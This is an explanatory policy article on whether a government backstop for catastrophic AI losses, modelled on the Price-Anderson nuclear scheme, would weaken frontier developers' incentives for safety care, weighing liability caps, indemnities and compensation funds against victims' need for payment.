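# Whether a government AI loss backstop subsidizes reckless frontier development

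## What a government backstop for AI losses would be

A government backstop for AI losses is a promise, made in advance, that the state will pay for damage from an AI disaster above a stated amount. It would mainly concern frontier developers, the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments have made similar promises about nuclear accidents and terrorist attacks, where one event can cost more than private insurers will cover. As of early December 2026, the United States has made no such promise for AI, though insurers and policy researchers have outlined one.

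Supporters want a backstop because the victims of a very large disaster would otherwise go mostly uncompensated, and because insurers may refuse to cover AI at all without one. Opponents expect it to make developers less careful, since the public would bear the worst losses. Which side is right depends largely on what the law promises and to whom, and people use the word "backstop" loosely on both points.

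### Who pays for a trillion-dollar loss

Suppose a cyberattack driven by one developer's model shuts down hospitals, power stations and payment systems across a continent for weeks, causing $1 trillion of damage. Investigators trace the attack to the model, and the victims sue.

The victims might lose in court. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that courts have few precedents on who is liable for harm done by an AI agent, a system that acts with little human supervision. The developer and the customer who deployed the model can each blame the other. But suppose the victims win in full.

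The court can then seize what the developer owns. Most of a frontier developer's value comes from the revenue investors expect it to earn, and a disaster on this scale would destroy much of that. Suppose what is left sells for $100 billion. That figure is invented, but even at three times the amount, the victims would still be $700 billion short. Shareholders lose their shares and owe nothing more. Insurance adds little, since OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, or 0.03 percent of the $1 trillion bill.

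Some $900 billion is left over. Economists call a firm in this position judgment-proof, meaning that it owns too little to pay the damages a court could award against it. The victims bear the rest unless the government steps in, and it very likely would cover part of it. The Japanese government had to intervene financially after the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, call the state society's de facto insurer of last resort and argue that it cannot credibly promise beforehand to refuse that role. If they are right, taxpayers already insure frontier AI to some unknown extent, without having set any terms. A formal backstop should then be compared with the realistic alternative, an improvised rescue.

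### Caps, indemnities and funds

Three legal devices are called backstops. A liability cap limits what a developer can be made to pay for one event. An indemnity is a government promise to pay the damages a developer owes. If the government makes this promise to the developer's insurer instead, it is called reinsurance. A compensation fund pays victims directly, regardless of what the developer owes.

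The trillion-dollar case shows how much the cap, the indemnity and the fund differ. In this example, the cap is $20 billion, and the indemnity has the same attachment point, meaning the government starts to pay once losses reach that amount. Neither the indemnity nor the fund has an upper limit, and the fund may sue the developer to recover what it has paid out.

| Law in force | Developer and its insurer pay | Government pays | Victims bear |
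|---|---|---|---|
| No special law | $100 billion | Nothing, unless it votes relief | $900 billion |
| Cap alone | $20 billion | Nothing, unless it votes relief | $980 billion |
| Indemnity alone | $20 billion | $980 billion | Nothing |
| Fund alone | $100 billion | $900 billion | Nothing |

A cap alone leaves victims worse off than no law at all. Victims fare the same under the indemnity and the fund, but only the indemnity saves the developer money ($80 billion).

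Each device can exist without the others. Private contracts already contain caps. OpenAI's standard business terms, for example, limit its liability to twelve months of a customer's fees, though the clause binds only the customer and not other people harmed by the model. The federal terrorism insurance program puts public money behind insurers without limiting what their policyholders owe. The Senate voted to renew it in September 2026, according to *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026). A compensation scheme needs neither a cap nor public money. Under a proposal published by Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the other AI companies would share whatever an insolvent developer could not pay.

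### What happens to the incentive to be careful

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss. Private insurers counter it by leaving the first part of each loss with the customer (the retention), carrying out inspections, and charging risky customers more. A backstop raises the same problem for losses from rare, very large events, because it removes some or all of a developer's exposure to them (its tail exposure).

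Suppose a precaution, such as a longer round of containment tests, would cut the chance of the trillion-dollar disaster from 1 percent to half a percent. That reduction is worth half a percent of $1 trillion, or $5 billion, to society. It is worth only $500 million to a developer with $100 billion to lose, and only $100 million if an indemnity covers the developer's losses above $20 billion. A developer that cares only about money chooses the level of spending on care, *x*, that minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, where *p*(*x*) is the chance of disaster at that level of spending and *L* is what the developer itself would lose. *L* is $1 trillion only if the developer can pay $1 trillion.

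In this example, the indemnity removes the developer's incentive to take precautions that cost between $100 million and $500 million. The developer already had no incentive to take those that cost between $500 million and $5 billion, because it is judgment-proof. Critics of a backstop have the smaller range in mind, while defenders tend to point to the larger one. Both effects are real, and their relative size depends on how much the developer has to lose, so an indemnity removes more incentive from a richer developer.

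All this concerns the care level, which is how carefully a developer does a risky thing. The activity level is how much of the risky thing it does. A court hearing a negligence claim will ask what tests the developer ran on the model, but seldom whether it should have trained the model at all, or trained as many models as it did. A backstop could therefore raise the total danger without changing the care taken over each model, if it persuades investors to pay for more models. Trout and colleagues note that many scholars doubt that ordinary accident law gets either level right for risks this extreme.

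### The nuclear model

Nearly every AI backstop proposal borrows from the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 to start a commercial nuclear power industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes the Act's purpose as encouraging private investment by capping each plant's liability. Congress meant to raise the activity level, in the sense used above.

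Private insurance pays first. Each reactor site must carry $500 million of liability cover, the most available on the market, at an average premium of about $1.5 million a year. If an accident costs more, every large reactor in the country owes a share of the excess, whoever caused it, up to about $158 million per reactor. The owners pay these "retrospective premiums" only after an accident. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the premiums from the 95 reactors in the scheme could reach about $15 billion, and the $500 million of insurance and a possible 5 percent surcharge bring the total to roughly $16.3 billion, which is the limit of the industry's liability for one incident.

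Plant owners owe at most $24.7 million per reactor in any one year, so collecting the full sum would take over six years. In return for the ceiling, they accept all liability for nuclear damage to the public. After a severe release, they must also give up most of their legal defenses, so victims don't have to prove who was at fault. No accident has yet drawn on the industry pool. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost insurers about $71 million, well within the private insurance cover.

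For large commercial reactors, Price-Anderson combines a liability cap with an industry pool and commits Congress only to consider what to do about losses above the cap. Congress must approve any payment under special procedures, and the act names no source for the funds. Writers on AI usually describe this as a further layer in which the government pays, which is more definite than the statute. The act does provide for public money in other cases. The Department of Energy may indemnify the contractors who run its own nuclear sites for their whole liability, currently limited to $16.6 billion per incident. For reactors under 100 megawatts, the government pays damages above the required insurance up to a total of $560 million.

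Damages could far exceed the ceiling. According to press accounts, public damages from the three-reactor accident at Fukushima have passed $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service puts the liability limit for a comparable American accident at $47.8 billion. Critics call the ceiling an unjustified subsidy, and estimates of its value to reactor owners vary widely. Congress has nonetheless extended the act repeatedly. The most recent extension, in 2024, lengthened the authority to cover newly licensed reactors by 40 years, to the end of 2065.

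### The proposals for AI

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) was an early attempt to apply layered insurance to AI. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would cover recurring losses short of catastrophe, and federally backed reinsurance would cover rare, extreme losses.

The fullest discussion since then is a July 2026 report by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Its 37 authors include people from insurers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI, though they do not necessarily all agree with every claim. Trout and colleagues judge that private markets could, with strain, cover AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, but that much larger losses would need government backing. They propose that frontier developers jointly own a mutual insurer, so that each has money at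 stake in the others' conduct, with a government layer above the private ones. They argue that by promising support in advance, the government can ask for something in exchange, such as security requirements, transparency or premiums, which it cannot do if it waits to improvise a rescue.

In September 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published Gregory Allen's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. The paper recommends that Congress prepare a layered backstop and "stage" it, collecting data on AI incidents first, so that the government does not promise to cover losses nobody can estimate. Private parties would bear about the first $500 million of losses, an industry pool in the low tens of billions would come next, and federal money would cover losses above that. The paper also recommends that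 Congress decide beforehand what kind of model failure counts, how large the losses must be, and which official certifies the event. As a warning, it cites a dispute over some $1.4 billion of insurance for the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, in which the drugmaker Merck and its insurers litigated for years over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied.

The numbers deserve less weight than they have received. CSIS attributes them to the AIUC-led report, but in that report the $500 million is the first layer of the nuclear scheme, and the low tens of billions is a judgment about what private markets can bear. Trout and colleagues call the proportions of their own AI scheme illustrative. The nuclear pool also does not transfer easily to AI. If five developers split a $20 billion pool, each would owe $4 billion, about 25 times what is owed per reactor, and the payment would come due just when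 a disaster had frightened customers away from all five. In the trillion-dollar case, the retention and pool together would cover about 2 percent of the loss.

The sketch also leaves open whether a developer would still owe anything above the industry pool. If it would, the scheme is closer to the compensation fund in the table. Otherwise it is an indemnity, and the critics' complaint applies in full. CSIS adds that if the private market copes without help, the backstop "would never trigger and thus would cost nothing." That is true of government spending, but a guarantee can change what its holder builds and what investors will fund even if it never pays a claim. The paper's stated aim is to speed up AI adoption, so more activity, at least among the businesses that use these models, would count as success.

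Both proposals come from interested parties. AIUC sells AI insurance and requires customers to pass an audit against its own standard, and a public layer above private cover would make that business safer to expand. Cristian Trout, the report's corresponding author, works at AIUC. He disclosed this in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), which covers research that he finished before joining and that AIUC did not fund. Two months after the report, Dattani, Trout and another AIUC colleague argued for the mutual insurer again in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026). The CSIS paper was funded by Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed private bodies to verify AI systems, and those bodies are another of the paper's four recommendations. A Fathom employee also co-wrote the AIUC-led report. These interests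 don't make the arguments wrong, but the two documents are not independent sources.

Washington has so far moved the other way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on September 15, 2026 that Congress should not give AI companies "a blank check on liability" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). A week later, *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quoted him ruling out both absolving the companies and having the government take responsibility for them, which would exclude both a cap and an indemnity. He was responding to a somewhat different request from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wanted a narrow waiver so that companies could hold certain safety conversations. That waiver has nothing to do with paying victims. OpenAI, however, had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harms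 from AI.

In October a House Democrat circulated a draft bill to make it easier to sue AI developers, Law360 reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The administration softened its position slightly the next month. The president's AI task force wanted agencies to ease liability so that companies would disclose more, according to Eastland (2026) in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*. China has gone further toward public support. In March 2026, four of its government bodies issued guidelines calling for a national system of risk reserves to back specialized insurance in favored technologies, including AI.

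## The case that a backstop rewards recklessness

Critics object to the part of a backstop that relieves the developer, such as a cap or an indemnity, because it lets a company keep the whole gain from a dangerous model while somebody else takes the worst of the loss. They therefore expect developers to take less care and invest more in such models. Even Trout, who favors a backstop, warned in January 2026 that ill-conceived ones "could simply subsidize risk-taking."

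### A smaller loss buys less care

Putting numbers into the earlier model of care shows how far care could fall. A developer spends *x* billion dollars on safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster from a starting value *p*₀ to *p*₀ · e^(−*kx*). The constant *k* measures how well safety money works. Let *p*₀ be 10 percent and *k* be 2, so that each billion dollars removes about 86 percent of the remaining chance. The disaster would do $1 trillion of damage, and *B* (the earlier *L*) is the part of it, in billions, that the developer bears. As before, the developer picks the spending that minimizes

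*x* + *p*₀ · e^(−*kx*) · *B*,

which is the cost of safety plus the expected loss. It keeps spending until one more dollar on safety saves only one dollar of expected loss. That happens when the chance of disaster has fallen to 1/(*kB*), and total spending is then ln(*k* · *p*₀ · *B*)/*k*.

| What the developer would lose | Safety spending | Chance of disaster | Expected damage to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
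| $1 trillion (the full damage) | $2.65 billion | 0.05% | $0.5 billion |
| $400 billion (all it has) | $2.19 billion | 0.125% | $1.25 billion |
| $15 billion (a liability cap) | $0.55 billion | 3.3% | $33 billion |

The final chance of disaster depends on *k* and *B*, the developer's possible loss, and is inversely proportional to *B*. The starting risk doesn't affect it, because a developer with a more dangerous model spends more on safety and reaches the same final chance. A cap that cuts the developer's possible loss from $400 billion to $15 billion therefore makes a disaster about 27 times as likely. The developer saves $1.6 billion on safety, and expected damage rises by about $32 billion.

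Judgment-proofness does much less harm in this example, adding only $0.75 billion of expected damage. Safety spending has falling returns, so the cheap precautions provide most of the risk reduction. A developer with $400 billion at stake still buys those and skips only the expensive ones, while one with $15 billion at stake skips many of the cheap ones too.

The 27-fold increase assumes that a disaster costs the capped developer only $15 billion. In practice, its customers might also leave and its best staff might quit. Suppose these losses come to $100 billion, which no cap would cover. *B* is then $115 billion, and the developer spends $1.57 billion on safety and accepts a 0.43 percent chance of disaster. The cap still makes the disaster more than three times as likely, but this is a far smaller effect than in the table. However, if safety spending were only a tenth as effective (*k* =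 0.2), a developer that stood to lose just the $15 billion would spend nothing on precautions and run the full 10 percent risk.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites economist T. Randolph Beard's point that limited assets can also encourage care by making it cheaper for a firm, because money spent on care is money that victims would otherwise collect after an accident. This discount equals the chance of the accident, so it is too small to matter for rare disasters. At a chance of 0.125 percent, it takes about an eighth of a cent off each dollar of safety spending.

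Trout (2024) gave a more serious reply in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. He proposed holding AI developers liable for catastrophes without proof of fault, but only up to a cap. He argued that safety investment against extreme risks is "likely inelastic," meaning it responds little to the size of the possible loss. Raising the cap much above $200 billion would then not make developers more careful, and they would only scale back their activity. He stated this in one sentence and gave no data.

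Trout's reply works only if, past some point, extra safety spending stops reducing the risk. Inelastic spending alone is not enough. In the care model, raising the developer's exposure from $200 billion to $1 trillion increases its safety budget by only 44 percent, from $1.84 billion to $2.65 billion, yet that increase cuts the chance of disaster by four fifths. With AI, extra spending could well stop helping past some point, because a company can't produce a scientific breakthrough just by doubling its budget. Trout reported in a 2025 article that many experts doubt whether refining present safety methods will be enough for more capable systems.

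But even the stronger claim supports only a high cap. If safety spending stops reducing risk beyond $1.84 billion, the amount that a $200 billion exposure would justify, then a $200 billion cap would not reduce care, but a $15 billion cap would still leave the chance of disaster at 3.3 percent. Under the AI proposals so far, public money would start covering losses somewhere in the tens of billions.

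Trout also defended a cap by pointing out that bankruptcy already limits what a developer can lose. If the cap is well above what the developer could pay, and the developer must carry insurance up to that level, it has more at stake than before. This is correct, but the argument fits a start-up with few assets much better than a technology giant. Trout later estimated that no company can buy more than $20 billion of liability cover. Alphabet and Microsoft each have net assets in the hundreds of billions, so a cap that insurers could cover in full would be far below what they could pay.

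### Cheaper capital, more development

A cap also raises the activity level because it lowers a firm's cost of capital, the return that its investors and lenders require. They require more when a disaster might wipe them out.

Suppose a new model costs $10 billion to build and will bring in $11 billion a year later. It has a 1 percent chance of causing the trillion-dollar disaster, in which the developer would lose $100 billion. The expected loss of $1 billion cancels the profit, so investors turn the project down. Capping the developer's loss at $15 billion reduces the expected loss to $150 million and leaves a return of 8.5 percent. Investors who want 5 percent now fund the model, although it is as dangerous as before. The expected damage is still $10 billion, so building the model benefits society only if people other than the developer gain more than $9 billion from it.

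Lenders make a similar calculation. If each year brings a 1 percent chance of a disaster that leaves creditors with nothing, they need about one percentage point of extra interest to break even. A cap that lets the developer pay and stay in business removes the need for that extra interest. On $50 billion of debt, that saves the developer about $500 million a year.

Supporters of a backstop describe the same mechanism but count it as a benefit. Trout and colleagues credit the nuclear scheme with giving utilities enough cover to make investing in nuclear power worthwhile. Trout also points to the months after the September 11, 2001 attacks, when insurers pulled back from covering terrorism. Major construction projects stalled because banks often required that cover before lending. Both sides largely agree that public protection brings in capital, but they disagree about whether the extra activity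 is worth its risks.

A backstop reduces care and makes capital cheaper only if somebody already takes the possible loss into account. According to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, the company's prospectus warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. It also disclosed a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that Anthropic's insurance had not fully paid for. The warning doesn't prove that investors have marked down the shares.

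Some developers may give potential losses almost no weight. Trout expects a "winner's curse" in frontier AI, where the company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. A cap would change little for a founder who puts the chance of disaster near zero, or for a developer that already expects a government rescue. The critics' argument therefore applies best to a large, well-advised company whose investors read its risk disclosures.

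### Who has to justify the cap

The economist Anthony Heyes, in a 2002 article on the Price-Anderson Act for the magazine Regulation, put the burden of proof on supporters of a liability cap. He started from the textbook case, in which a cost is external when it falls on people outside the deal that created it, as fallout from a reactor falls on the neighbors. If the operator has to pay that cost, it takes the right amount of care and runs the right number of plants. A liability cap deliberately keeps part of the cost external, so in the textbook case nobody should adopt one.

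Real economies have many market failures at once, so Heyes applied the theory of the second best, which holds that removing one failure can make matters worse if it was offsetting another. A cap that encourages too much nuclear power might, for example, offset a separate failure that leads to too little. But if two failures push in the same direction, removing one is even more worthwhile. Heyes concluded that anyone who wants to keep a cost external must name the other failure and show that the cap counteracts it.

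Heyes rejected two arguments for skipping this test. The first was that a liability cap is not a subsidy until an accident exceeds it. Heyes replied that if the government offered to pay his car insurance, he would be better off whether or not he crashed. The second was Vice President Dick Cheney's warning that without renewal of the Price-Anderson Act, "nobody's going to invest in nuclear power plants." Heyes granted that this might be true but saw no reason in it to renew the Act, because an activity that needs a subsidy to exist may not be worth having. Supporters of the subsidy still have to explain why investors can't see the activity's value or can't collect enough of it.

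Heyes acknowledged that he had little hard evidence that the cap had made plants less safe. He also accepted that inspectors can stop an operator from skimping on safety even when skimping would be profitable. But a cap makes safety depend more on inspectors, and he was skeptical of relying on them.

Defenders of a cap for AI could point to two obvious market failures that it would offset. One is the infant-industry argument, that a young industry needs shelter until it can support itself. Congress had this in mind for nuclear power in 1957, and Heyes thought it perfectly coherent at the time. The argument works when investors are too cautious to fund a promising technology through its early losses, but frontier developers have found investors willing to do so. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, after it lost an estimated $5 billion on revenue of $3.7 billion the year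 before.

The infant-industry argument is stronger for AI insurers, who are new to the risk and have little loss data. That might justify public reinsurance for a while, but not reducing what developers owe. Temporary protection also tends to last. Congress expected to need the Price-Anderson Act for only ten years, and it is still in force.

The stronger candidate is that AI brings benefits its developers can't capture. If a model helps a university find a new drug, patients gain far more than the developer earns in fees, so developers may build too little. Trout argued in 2024 that AI's potential benefits to others justify keeping insurance premiums affordable. In the funding example above, outside benefits of more than $9 billion would make the risky model worth building.

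A cap is still a poor way to pay for such benefits, because it is worth more to developers of more dangerous models. Removing $85 billion of exposure is worth $850 million to a developer with a 1 percent chance of disaster and $8.5 million to one with a 0.01 percent chance, even if the safer model does more good. Heyes argued that a government that wants more of an industry should subsidize it openly with cash and leave the incentives for safe operation alone. For AI, that could mean research grants or paying for hospitals to use the models.

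Two other market failures already leave too little safety in AI development, and a cap would add to the shortfall. *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman 2025) describes the race between developers as a prisoner's dilemma. A company that moves computing power and staff from capabilities to safety may lose ground to rivals that don't, so each cuts corners even if all would prefer to be careful. Companies also have too little incentive to fund safety research, because the one that pays for a discovery shares much of the benefit with competitors. A cap could still pass Heyes's test if the benefits of AI that developers don't capture were large enough, but its defenders would have to show that they are and explain why they chose a cap over a grant.

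### The critics of liability limits for AI

Recent critics have mostly written about liability limits in general, and seldom about a public backstop. Their arguments count against a cap or an indemnity, but much less against a compensation fund that can recover its money from the developer.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has made the most sustained case. *The case for AI liability* (Weil 2025) stresses harm to third parties, who never chose to deal with the developer. Unlike unhappy customers, who can go to a competitor, a stranger whose hospital loses power has no leverage over the developer. Weil also objects that negligence law neglects the activity level. A court asks whether an SUV driver was speeding, for example, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. He wants strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so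 that it has to weigh whether to build a model as well as which tests to run.

Weil responds to the objection that this would choke off innovation by arguing that, if AI is as promising as its advocates believe, developers will still have very strong reasons to invest after paying for the risks. This answers the infant-industry argument well, but it is a weaker answer on uncaptured benefits, because those are by definition not part of a developer's profits.

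In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a state study of frontier models, Weil and Arnold (2025) discussed safe harbors, which are laws that protect a company from lawsuits if it follows certain listed practices. They warned that a safe harbor would greatly weaken the incentive to take any precaution not on the list. A developer would have reason to publish a safety plan if the law required one, but no legal reason to fix a danger that the legislature hadn't thought of. Weil and Arnold allowed that limits on liability may make sense where courts would often blame the wrong party, as in medicine, where patients get hurt even when doctors follow the rules. But they thought the case for liability was strongest for extreme risks, which are the risks that a backstop would cover.

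*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported that SB 3444, an Illinois bill that OpenAI backed, would free frontier developers from liability for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion of property damage. The exemption would apply only if the developer had a public safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In the care model, this sets *B* at zero for the worst disasters, so a developer has nothing to lose from them and spends nothing on preventing them. The exception for recklessness restores some incentive, but Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill set the bar very low and that intent would be very hard to prove where AI is involved. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible."

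Anthropic opposed the Illinois bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card." In May 2026 OpenAI, the bill's best-known corporate supporter, told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the liability shield and had backed the bill for its other provisions, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). Both companies have since endorsed a stricter bill, SB 315.

Other critics want the law to move in the opposite direction. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) outlines model legislation that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that the most powerful companies can't be trusted to take reasonable care, and that one failure could do more damage than any victim or insurer could absorb. But the developer couldn't pay for damage that large either,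 so strict liability alone won't make it as careful as it would be if it could pay.

### Charging developers for the protection

Supporters of a backstop answer much of this by proposing that the developer pay for its cover. In the care model, suppose the government bears the $985 billion above a $15 billion cap and charges a fee equal to its expected loss. The developer then minimizes its safety spending plus the chance of disaster times the full $1 trillion ($15 billion through liability and $985 billion through the fee). It spends $2.65 billion on safety, and the chance of disaster falls to 0.05 percent. This is safer than ordinary liability, which stops at the developer's $400 billion.

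The fee has to fall when the developer takes more care. A fixed fee may deter some projects, but once a developer has paid it, extra safety spending brings no discount, and the chance of disaster returns to 3.3 percent. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, found this fault in the nuclear scheme, which set a plant's indemnity fee by multiplying its maximum power output by a fixed figure, so an operator could lower the fee by designing a smaller plant but not by running it more safely.

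Trout proposed charging AI developers a fee for each training run based on its risk. A government agency would estimate the damage from various disasters, and experts, including the developers, would estimate in regular surveys how likely each one is. To encourage honesty, respondents would earn more for answers that proved more common than respondents had predicted. Developers would still have a reason to understate the danger, so he suggested ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee.

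Weil and Arnold would accept a tax on AI risk in principle, but they consider it impractical because nobody can measure the risk beforehand. They prefer liability because a court can measure the harm afterwards, and they compare it to a carbon price, which makes polluters pay for the damage they cause. If they are right, a backstop fee would be largely guesswork and could do little to restore the care that a liability cap removes. But liability works only until the developer runs out of money. For larger disasters, Weil has proposed punitive damages in smaller cases that point to the same underlying danger, so that the developer pays while it is still solvent. Trout objects that courts would have to guess at those damages too, and that developers might find it cheaper to hire better lawyers than to build safer models.

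## The case that unpaid victims are the greater wrong

Defenders of a backstop argue that without one, victims of a disaster would get nothing more once the developer's money ran out, however much a court had awarded them. These defenders consider it regrettable if a backstop makes developers less careful, but they think it is worse to leave people with ruinous losses they did nothing to cause.

### Liability that pays nobody

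In the trillion-dollar case, victims are owed $1 trillion under unlimited liability but collect $100 billion, or 10 cents on the dollar. They could easily get less, because in a bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on particular assets collect from those assets first, and accident victims share the remainder with the firm's other creditors. If such lenders took $40 billion from the sale of data centers and chips, victims would get at most 6 cents on the dollar.

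Early plaintiffs can also exhaust the company's assets before later ones reach court. *Judges as Statesmen* (1978), a commentary in the Environmental Law Reporter, credited the Price-Anderson Act with avoiding this "race to the courthouse." The act provides a plan for dividing the money, which protects people whose claims arise up to 20 years after the accident.

### Strangers without cover

The third parties in Weil's argument, who never chose to deal with the developer, may also have no insurance that covers the loss.

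Insurers paid 51 percent of the roughly $38 billion that government, charities and insurers paid out after the attacks of September 11, 2001, according to a RAND Institute for Civil Justice count cited in KPAX's *September 11th Victim Aid and Compensation Fast Facts* (2019). They paid partly because they had not yet excluded terrorism from many ordinary policies.

AI risk is now in a similar position. Trout and colleagues find that most of it falls under "silent coverage," meaning policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers have begun to write exclusions, and Trout and colleagues advise them to exclude at least the AI catastrophes they now cover silently. That may be sound advice for insurers, but it would leave victims with less cover. Life and health policies would probably still pay for some of the harm, so the gap would be widest for property, wages and business income.

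### A refusal nobody would believe

Before a disaster, a government might want to announce that it will never cover the losses. If people believed this, businesses would insure themselves and investors would ask developers harder questions. But after the disaster, the announcement has no further use, and keeping to it would only hurt people who had lost their homes or wages. People expect the government to pay at that point, so they don't believe the announcement.

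Trout (2024) argues that the state is the insurer of last resort because it can't credibly commit to refusing victims relief or to letting a critical industry fail. Bank rescues suggest that he is right about critical industries. If so, refusing to legislate a backstop doesn't prevent moral hazard.

A commitment to turn away millions of injured people would be close to impossible for an elected government to keep. A commitment to let a developer's shareholders lose everything would be much easier to keep, even if hospitals depended on the developer's models, because a bankruptcy court could sell the models to a new owner who kept them running. Trout's argument is therefore stronger as a reason to settle in advance what victims will get than as a reason to protect the developer.

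Congress's response to September 11 is an example of improvised terms. The president signed the Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act 11 days after the attacks. *Final Report of the Special Master* (Feinberg, Biros and colleagues, 2004) describes the act's express purpose as financial help for an airline industry that might otherwise collapse. The act limited each airline's liability to the insurance it carried and created a fund for the injured and bereaved. Congress could no longer charge the airlines a premium for that protection, or set safety conditions in advance, because the loss had already occurred. This is good evidence for the defenders, because the airlines got a cap anyway without having paid the public for it.

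### When insurers pull out

A disaster can also hurt people it did not directly affect, if insurers respond by withdrawing cover everywhere. Trout and colleagues cite September 11 as an example. In 2026 dollars, they put the loss of life at $14 billion, the loss of property at $42 billion, and the total cost, including lost economic output, at about $150 billion. Roughly $94 billion of that, or 63 percent, was therefore indirect.

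According to the report, property insurance premiums rose by 5 percent and insurers added exclusions for terrorism, and the lack of cover stalled construction and grounded commercial aviation. After an AI catastrophe, a hospital using a safe model from an unrelated developer could lose its cover in the same way and have to switch the model off.

The report uses this to warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output. The September 11 figures alone don't support that, because total costs then were about 2.7 times the direct damage, which would turn $100 billion into $270 billion. The larger estimate rests on studies of cyber catastrophes, which add up lost output over five years, and on the concern that a disaster would burst an AI investment bubble. The September 11 figures also don't show how much of the indirect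 loss came from missing insurance. The report attributes most of it to a "fear factor" among consumers, which a backstop can do little to reduce.

Where missing insurance is the problem, public reinsurance would address it directly, without a liability cap.

### The bargain in Duke Power

Defenders of a cap also argue that victims do better with a smaller sum they are sure to get than with a larger one they may never collect. The leading statement of this argument is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978), which upheld the Price-Anderson cap.

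The case began in 1973, when an environmental group, a labor union and 40 people living near two planned nuclear plants in the Carolinas sued the plants' owner, Duke Power, and the federal regulator. At the time, the act limited liability for one accident to $560 million. By 1978, $315 million of that would have come from the owners of the country's 63 licensed reactors, $140 million from private insurance and $105 million from the federal government.

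Official estimates of the possible damage were much higher than the cap. A 1957 government study put a worst case at 3,400 immediate deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage, and the cap would have covered 8 percent of that sum. *Accidents and Bookies*, a 1977 commentary on the case, cites a later official forecast of $1.7 billion in damage from a major accident at a small plant, of which the cap would have covered 33 percent.

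The trial judge, McMillan (1977), struck down the cap in *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*. He found that $560 million bore no rational relation to the possible losses, since deaths or major injuries to 500 or 1,000 people could exceed it even without property damage. He accepted that a meltdown would devastate even a company as large as Duke, but still thought a low cap would tend to make it less careful. The cap also applied to accidents that an operator caused deliberately or through gross negligence.

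McMillan then examined what the neighbors got in exchange. Operators had to give up their legal defenses, but in his view this was worth almost nothing, because North Carolina courts already held people liable for very dangerous activities, such as blasting rock, without proof of fault. The money would also come slowly, because payments would stop at 15 percent of the limit, or $84 million, until a court approved a plan for distributing the rest. He wrote that an airline passenger who accepts limited liability can choose to stay home, while a nuclear plant's neighbor "has no option at all." He compared the hope that a future Congress would make up the difference to the optimism of Mr. Micawber, the Dickens character who is always sure that something will turn up.

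He also held that the cap denied the neighbors equal protection of the law. The whole country gained from nuclear power, but the people who happened to live under the fallout would bear the losses from an accident.

The Supreme Court reversed him. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for six justices, treated the act as ordinary economic regulation, so the residents had to prove it arbitrary and irrational, and he found that they had not. He reasoned that any ceiling would be somewhat arbitrary and that an accident costing more than $560 million was extremely unlikely. He rejected the worry that the cap would make utilities less careful, because it left the licensing process unchanged and because the utility itself might suffer the largest losses and go bankrupt. The other three justices agreed with the result but thought that the Court should not have decided the constitutional question.

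Burger compared the act with what victims would realistically get without it. They would have to prove their case against a utility or parts maker whose money might run out early. The act gave them a fund of $560 million, no need to prove fault, and a promise from Congress to take whatever further action it thought necessary. He considered that a fair substitute, and doubted that the court-approved plan would cause more delay than thousands of ordinary lawsuits.

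The ruling settled what Congress may do, which is a much lower bar than what it should do. It also relied on the promise of further help, and *Judges as Statesmen* pointed out that Congress hadn't specified how much help it would give or how firmly it was bound to give it. The commentary warned that without that help, victims could be left with 10 cents on the dollar or less. Victims also get 10 cents on the dollar from the judgment-proof developer in the trillion-dollar case.

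Whether such a bargain helps victims depends on how much the defendant can pay. Let *A* be the most the developer could pay, *q* the chance that victims would win in court, and *F* the assured fund. If the damage is larger than both *A* and *F*, suing brings victims *qA* on average, so they gain from the bargain when *F* is greater than *qA*. A $20 billion fund is better for victims than certain victory in court against a start-up worth $5 billion. If the developer could pay $100 billion, the fund is better only when the chance of winning is below 20 percent, and if it could pay $400 billion, only when that chance is below 5 percent. Legal fees and delay would raise these thresholds somewhat.

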